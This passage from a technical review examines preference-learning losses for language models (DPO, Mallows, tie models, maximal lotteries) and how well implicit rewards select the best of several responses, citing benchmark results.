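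After these changes, φ only gives some prompts more influence than others. Tang and Feng estimate it from a language model's uncertainty, extending a method that Chen and others proposed for pairs. Prompts count for more when the model is confident in its next-token predictions. This confidence is a questionable proxy for agreement among annotators, since a model can be sure how to word an answer that people disagree about.

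### Tests with a reward model as the annotator

For their experiments, Tang and Feng started from three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote five responses to every prompt in the UltraFeedback training set, about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked them. Methods that learn from pairs received the top and bottom responses. The others received the winner of five, or the first two in order. GPT-4.1 mini judged the results. The table gives the win rates for Llama, in per cent:

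| Training loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| DPO, top and bottom | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Softmax, one winner | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Softmax, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows, top and bottom | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
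| Mallows, one winner | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

The Mallows loss on the top two responses has the highest score in every column. (SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides by the length of the response and needs no reference policy, scored 44.2 on the length-corrected measure but did worse than this on the others.) The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is almost 13 points above DPO's, but the length-corrected rate is less than one point above it. The other base models show a similar gap:

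| Base model | Length-corrected, DPO | Length-corrected, Mallows | Raw, DPO | Raw, Mallows | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 53.0 | 32.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.3 | 29.6 | 19.9 | 37.6 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the new losses train the models to write longer answers, and the judge favours longer answers. Some of that extra length may be useful, in which case the correction removes part of a real improvement. But after the correction, only Mistral shows a clear gain, and Gemma gets worse. For Llama, changing the loss from DPO to Mallows on the same pairs raised the raw win rate by 8.5 points but lowered the corrected one by 1.9.

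The advantage also depends on the judge. When GPT-5 mini judged the Llama models on Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9%, the Mallows loss on the top two 25.8%, and the one-winner softmax loss 25.1%. The Mallows loss on pairs scored slightly higher, at 27.4%, but its margin of error overlaps with DPO's. For Gemma, the Mallows loss on the top two still led slightly, 51.0% to 49.4%.

DPO on all pairs did worst of the trained models in the table. It used the seven pairs that follow from knowing the first two of five responses, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. The softmax and Mallows losses each took 3.5 hours, whether trained on single winners or the top two. The poor result for DPO on all pairs is probably weak evidence about the choice rule, since splitting a ranking into all its pairs preserves the odds under the Plackett–Luce model. A plausible cause is that the policy received about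 seven times as many updates on the same prompts and moved too far.

Tang and Feng also varied how much of the ranking the Mallows loss used. With the top two, three and four of five responses, the length-corrected rates were 42.0, 41.1 and 39.9, and the Arena-Hard scores were 37.2, 37.7 and 37.4. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and add noise. The top-two loss needed only about 40% of the training data to match DPO trained on all of it.

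None of these results show which rule describes people's choices. Testing whether people would choose A over C two times in three or four times in five requires data on how often they choose each, which a reward model with fixed scores does not provide. The experiments compare the losses as training methods, and for that purpose it hardly matters that the smoothed Mallows loss no longer corresponds to a set of probabilities.

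### Separating the loss from the model of choice

Zhou and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction, and ask how far a developer can change the loss without giving up a theory of human choice. They divide DPO into three parts that a developer can choose separately:

- the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which determines how to compute a reward from the policy's probabilities
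- a function F that turns a difference in reward into the probability of choosing one response over another
- the loss that compares this prediction with the recorded choice.

Both the penalty and the loss come from a proper loss, meaning one that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. Zhou and colleagues justify this for the penalty by imagining repeated rounds of training, in which the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next. The penalty should then be smallest when the policy does not change.

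DPO uses the logarithmic loss in both places. The KL penalty is hard to replace because, as Zhou and colleagues prove, with more than two responses the logarithmic loss is the only proper loss whose value for a response depends on that response's probability alone. With any other penalty, the reward of a response also depends on the probabilities of responses that nobody has sampled. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by adding up a separate yes-or-no loss for each response, so the difference between two rewards depends only on the probabilities of those two responses.

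Their main theorem is that, for any strictly increasing training loss and any suitable F, a strictly proper loss connects the two. They conclude that developers no longer need to justify a loss by a particular model of choice, and that the loss need not be convex.

This result is weaker than it appears. A proper loss for pairs has two parts, one that applies when the first response wins and one that applies when it loses. The theorem matches the training loss to one part and constructs the other. But the training data always list the winner first, so training applies the same function to wins and losses. The constructed part agrees with this function for DPO's logistic loss, but not in general.

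The theorem guarantees that a choice model and a proper loss exist, but not that training recovers the annotators' choice probabilities. For example, the smoothed Mallows loss for pairs is strictly increasing in the loser's reward minus the winner's, so the theorem applies. If q is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first response wins, the matching proper loss is q when that response loses and q − ln q when it wins. The average of this loss is lowest when q equals the true probability. The actual training loss is also q when the first response loses, but 1 − q when it wins, so training drives q to 1 whenever the first response wins more than half the time.

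Zhou and colleagues tested one non-convex loss on Gemma 2 2B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The model trained with this loss won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons against a model trained with an exponential loss at three settings, averaged over two runs. They call this a toy experiment, and it does not include DPO's own loss.

### Declining to choose

The function F may also allow annotators to abstain. Zhou and colleagues require only that F(Δ) + F(−Δ) be at most one, where Δ is the difference in reward. If annotators choose A over C 70% of the time and C over A 20% of the time, they decline to choose the remaining 10% of the time.

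Economists usually model abstention by adding an outside option, such as "neither", with its own utility. This is awkward for DPO, because comparing a response with a fixed standard requires Z(x). Someone who picks "neither" also thinks both responses are bad, whereas Zhou and colleagues model people who find two responses hard to compare. In their example, a poll to choose a keynote speaker, voters may lean towards one of two candidates, but many abstain because the candidates' profiles are so different. One of their axioms requires a chain of intermediate candidates between the two, with profiles that change gradually enough that nobody abstains between neighbours.

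Another axiom is that people never abstain when choosing between two copies of the same option. This makes F(0) equal to one half, and since F depends only on the difference in reward, nobody abstains between two different responses with equal rewards either. Abstention can then happen only when one response is better. Two pairs with the same difference in reward also have the same rate of abstention, even if one pair is much harder to compare. So the formula captures difficulty of comparison only to the extent that it goes with a gap in reward. (The paper also counts losses with a fixed margin, as in SimPO, as compatible with its theory. A positive margin puts F(0) below one half, which satisfies the inequality but not the axiom.)

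The proposed loss uses only records that have a winner, so the policy learns nothing from the abstentions themselves.

Very little of this applies to more than two responses. The choice probabilities are all for pairs, and F does not determine the probabilities when annotators choose among three. The formula for the reward still holds, so a developer could put the new reward into the softmax rule and train on choices from larger sets, but that would mean assuming IIA again.

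### Ties

A tie is different from an abstention, because the annotator has compared the responses and found them about equally good. Ties should therefore be most common when the rewards are close. Developers usually discard them, but two models from statistics give them a probability. If w₁ and w₂ are the choice weights of the two responses, the chance that the first one wins is

Rao–Kupper: w₁ / (w₁ + νw₂)

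Davidson: w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 2ν√(w₁w₂))

Exchanging the weights gives the probability that the second response wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The parameter ν sets how common ties are, but its scale differs between the models. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that annotators cannot detect a difference smaller than ln ν. Davidson (1970) instead wanted the odds of winning to equal the ratio of the weights, as in Luce's rule.

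Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, build a DPO loss from each. They assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. In the running example, the predictions are:

| Pair | Model | A wins | A loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Rao–Kupper | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
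| A and B | Davidson | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| A and C | Rao–Kupper | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| A and C | Davidson | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Under the Davidson model, A still beats B twice as often as it loses. Under the Rao–Kupper model, A wins 2.8 times as often as it loses, because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker response's wins.

For a recorded tie, both losses push the difference in implicit reward towards zero. Chen and colleagues tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model produced 32 versions of each sentence, which an automatic metric scored. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version labelled the winner, made the translations worse. With the new losses and the ties included, the policy reached about the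 same quality as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference policy.

Policies trained with the new losses also predicted ties better. With β = 0.1, the researchers used each policy's implicit rewards in the Rao–Kupper formula to sort unseen pairs into clear preferences and ties. The policy trained with DPO on clear pairs alone classified 87% of the clear pairs and 33% of the ties correctly. The policy trained with the Rao–Kupper loss classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties correctly. These ties were pairs with near-equal scores on an automatic metric, and human annotators may call a tie for other reasons.

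Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use the Rao–Kupper formula with a lower threshold, at which equally good responses tie about a quarter of the time. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which up to 30% were ties, and report that their models predicted preferences more accurately than models trained with DPO. They also report gains when the training data contained no ties. The loss is then DPO's with a fixed margin subtracted from the reward difference, so those gains must come from the margin.

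Both formulas cover only pairs, and ties complicate extending them to larger sets. With a threshold, an annotator may call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, yet prefer A to C. No ranking of the three fits these answers, even one that allows ties, so a theory of ties in larger sets would need a new definition of coherence.

### Choosing a response when preferences run in a circle

All the rules so far give each response a reward, which ranks the responses. But one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, even when every individual has a consistent ranking. No single ranking then agrees with all three majorities. A developer can still decide what the model should produce, without using a reward.

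*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a voting rule that selects a response at random from a maximal lottery. A lottery assigns a probability to each response. The margin of one response over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if a response drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero over a response drawn from any other lottery. It is also an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name a response and score its margin over the other player's response.

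If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always selects it. In the running example, that response is A. If three responses beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, the lottery selects each with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that 70% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so the margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The lottery then selects A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Its average margin against A is zero, because it draws C, which beats A by 0.2, twice as often as B, which loses to A by 0.4. Its average margins against B and C are also zero.

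Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare the maximal lottery with RLHF using an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The maximal lottery always selects blue, which most people put first. RLHF favours red, because a reward fitted to pairwise comparisons follows win rates, and red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Without green, RLHF would also favour blue.

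Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that a language model can learn to approximate a maximal lottery through Nash learning from human feedback. This method uses the probability that people prefer one response to another, which need not come from a reward, to find a policy that no competing response beats more than half the time. They report that in controlled experiments it followed the majority's preference, handled circular preferences and resisted the influence of irrelevant alternatives more reliably than standard RLHF.

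Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim that maximal lotteries satisfy "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in a probabilistic sense. They mean the condition on group decisions from social choice theory, not Luce's condition of the same name, which maximal lotteries violate. In the uneven circle above, the lottery selects A and B equally often from all three responses, but always selects A if C is removed.

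The lottery's probabilities are not even coherent, since adding C raises B's share from zero to a quarter. This would rule it out as a model of annotators, but its purpose is to determine how often the language model should produce each response, given the annotators' preferences. Because it selects a majority favourite every time, it also ignores the size of the majority. It treats a response that 51% of people prefer to each alternative the same as one that everybody prefers.

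## How well a trained policy's implicit reward picks the best response

Developers can use a trained policy to select responses as well as to predict annotators' choices. For example, they can generate several answers to a user's question and show only the best one. The implicit rewards must rank the answers correctly, but their exact values do not matter.

### Three ways to select

Given a set of responses, a developer can take the one with the highest implicit reward, take the one that the policy is most likely to produce, or draw one at random in proportion to the policy's probabilities. In the first version of the running example, the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the trained policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The three methods then give different results:

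| Method | Response selected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest implicit reward | A | 1.39 |
| Highest probability under the policy | B | 0.69 |
| Sampling from the policy | A 40%, B 50%, C 10% | 0.90 |

Picking the most probable response does worse than sampling, because that response's high probability comes from the reference policy. The implicit reward corrects for this but takes more compute, since the trained policy and the reference policy both have to process every response.

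The candidates usually come from a language model. Selecting the highest-scoring of N samples is called best-of-N sampling. If a developer draws two responses from the trained policy above and keeps the one with the higher implicit reward, the result is A 64% of the time, and the average reward rises from 0.90 to 1.13. With four draws, it rises to 1.30. These gains depend on the implicit reward ordering the responses correctly. A larger set is more likely to include a good response, but also more likely to include a bad one with a score inflated enough to be selected instead.

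### What success on pairs implies for larger sets

Suppose annotators prefer the best response to each of K − 1 equally good rivals with probability p. Its choice weight is then p/(1 − p) times that of each rival, so under the softmax rule they choose it from the full set with probability

P = 1 / [ 1 + (K − 1)(1 − p)/p ]

| Responses in the set | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
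| 4 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

To be picked more than half the time from a set of four, the best response has to beat each rival more than 3/4 of the time. In a set of nine, this threshold rises to 8/9.

A benchmark's pairwise accuracy is not the p in this formula, which describes annotators whose choices vary on a single set of responses. A policy's implicit rewards are fixed once training ends, so it either ranks the right response first in a given set or doesn't. An accuracy of 80% on pairs is an average over many prompts, and what it implies for sets of four depends on how the errors are distributed among the sets. If the policy ranks the right response below all three rivals on a fifth of the prompts and makes no other mistakes, it also picks the right response from 80% of the sets. If it makes the same number of mistakes but never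 more than one per set, it gets 60% of the sets wrong and picks the right response from only 40%.

Low accuracy can also reflect disagreement among annotators. In the running example, the implicit reward is exactly right, but always choosing the response with the higher reward matches 71% of the pairwise records, if annotators judge each pair equally often. Always choosing A matches only 57% of the picks from three responses.

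### Tests with four responses

Early benchmarks used pairs of responses. *RewardBench* (2024) tests models, including DPO-trained ones, by counting how often they score the chosen response above the rejected one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. It has 1,865 prompts, and in five of its six domains a model must find the one right response among four, so guessing scores 25%.

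Malik and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs in best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The average quality of a reward model's selections had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score.

The top of their table consists of explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score, and language models acting as judges. Some entries further down carry the label "Tulu 8B DPO", which is easy to misread. They are explicit reward models that Malik and colleagues trained starting from a DPO policy, so their scores don't measure that policy's implicit reward. (The best of them scored 68.7%, against 68.2% for the best one that started from the same model before DPO.)

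Zhou and Li (2026) score implicit rewards in *RMGAP*, using both pairs and sets of four responses. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long. Another model wrote four versions of the prompt, each describing a situation that suits one of the responses. For instance, a lawyer drafting a document needs the terse definition of armed robbery, while someone running a workshop for teenagers needs the chatty one. Each version has two paraphrases.

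Each response is the right answer to one version of the prompt, so a model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four responses in the same order scores exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on sets. To do better, its ranking has to depend on what the user asked for. The table compares two explicit reward models with two DPO policies scored by implicit reward. The last column gives the softmax formula's result for a pair accuracy of p.

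| Model | Reward | Pairs | Best of four | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% | 43.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% | 35.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% | 29.3% |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% | 28.5% |

Both implicit rewards are only a little better than guessing. The formula's predictions are fairly close but always too low. One likely reason is that some prompts are easier than others. If a model is at chance on half the prompts and has a p of 0.9 on the rest, its accuracy is 70% on pairs and 50% on sets of four. A p of 0.7 on every prompt would give the same accuracy on pairs but only 44% on sets of four.

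These scores depend heavily on the benchmark. Another Skywork model, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored 84.1% there but 46.6% on sets of four responses in Zhou and Li's tests. The prompts and responses in those tests are synthetic, and the response counted as correct is the one for which a language model wrote the prompt, so human users might choose differently.

Because the two Tulu models share a base model, the eight-point gap between them on sets of four responses is suggestive. But Zhou and Li used both models as released, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Response length may also matter, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The most verbose responses are on average about twice as long as the tersest, so their rewards can more easily be very high or very low.

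### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

A fair comparison needs the same data, loss and starting model for both kinds of reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained such pairs of models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on new examples like the training data, on the same kind of examples with different wording (paraphrased or translated, for instance), and on examples from other subjects. The table gives the average accuracy on pairs:

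| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Similar examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Similar examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
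| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does worse when the wording changes, and in chat it also does worse on similar examples. When the subject changes, it does as well or better, but Razin and colleagues do not explain why.

Every class of equivalent rewards contains an implicit reward, as an earlier section showed, so the gap must come from the particular reward that training produces, not from a limit on what implicit rewards can express. Razin and colleagues worked out how a training step on one pair changes the reward of a response outside the training data, and they trace the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words.

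An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers. If the representations stay fixed and only the weights change, a step on the pair (y_w, y_l) changes the reward of a new response y by a positive multiple of

⟨h(y), h(y_w) − h(y_l)⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The reward rises if the new response is closer to the winner than to the loser in this sense. Since representations largely capture meaning, that can happen even if the new response and the winner have no words in common.

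Training changes the implicit reward of a new response by a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a token from that response with a token from a training response. When the tokens match, terms from the preferred training response work much as they do for an explicit reward, but when the tokens differ, a term can have the opposite sign, especially if either token would fit in the other's place. Next-token probabilities add up to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of the same answer worded differently.

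In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

They also prove that an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens that never appeared in training, provided that responses are one token long and representations are fixed. Real responses are longer, and the experiments trained the whole network, so the main support for the explanation is that the measured accuracies follow the pattern it predicts.

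Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This counts against another explanation, that the model has a harder job because it must learn to do both. A policy can give every correct answer a reward higher by δ than every wrong one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is 4 when β = 0.5 and δ = ln 2. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts could then separate right answers from wrong ones while still solving it at most four times in a million.

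They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%, but the model could not generate a single correct route.

Implicit and explicit rewards also differ in two other ways. An implicit reward uses the representations at every token of the response, whereas an explicit one normally uses only the last token's, and an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Neither giving explicit models the intermediate representations nor removing the reference policy from implicit ones explained the gap in accuracy. Razin and colleagues still expect that other factors contribute to it.

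### Ranking by the policy's own probability

In an earlier paper, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a trained policy's probability, rather than its implicit reward, is higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, it was higher only 42% of the time on a set of human judgements. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and adjusting for length raised the figure to 54%.

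Chen and colleagues attribute the poor ranking mostly to the reference policy. Let c be the logarithm of π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x), which is positive when the reference policy favours the rejected response. They prove that the trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on it is at most −log σ(βc). In the first version of the running example, the reference policy produces B five times as often as A, so with β = 0.5 the loss on a record of A beating B would have to fall to 0.37 for the trained policy to rank the pair correctly. The loss at the optimum is 0.41, so the trained policy still produces B more often.

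The obstacle can be much larger with long responses. If c is 50 and β is 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to less than 0.007. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

They also calculated that perfect training could typically have brought Zephyr's figure to about 99%. That estimate treats unanimous votes as almost certain preferences, which require very large changes in probability. If a larger panel would have disagreed, the attainable figure is lower.

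Chen and colleagues consider the accuracy of ranking two texts by the policy's probability more important in practice than the accuracy of the implicit reward, because users see samples from the policy. But this ranking accuracy is a poor indicator of the quality of those samples. In their experiments, the quality of the model's answers rose with ranking accuracy early in training, then fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The result is mainly a reason not to use the policy's probability as the score when selecting from a fixed set.

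### Accuracy and choice probabilities

None of the studies cited here compares a DPO policy's predicted choice probabilities with how often annotators choose each response. Accuracy cannot replace this comparison, because the predicted probabilities can change a great deal while the order of the responses stays the same, as the earlier calculations with different values of β showed.

Some measurements do use the size of the differences in reward. One domain of RewardBench 2 has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. This domain tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, but multiplying all the rewards by the same number would not change the result. Razin and colleagues report average gaps in reward after dividing by the rewards' standard deviation, which also removes the scale. The earlier experiment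 on ties depended on the scale, but its only reported result was how many pairs the policy sorted correctly.

A direct test would collect many sets of responses in which the policy's top-ranked response has a predicted probability of about 0.57 of being chosen, and count how often annotators choose it. The test would need choices from people who sometimes disagree, because a benchmark with one fixed right answer per prompt has no variation to predict. Testing pairs as well would help to locate an error. If the predictions held for pairs but failed for sets of four, the softmax rule would be at fault. A failure on pairs would suggest a problem with the implicit reward, its scale or the Bradley–Terry model.
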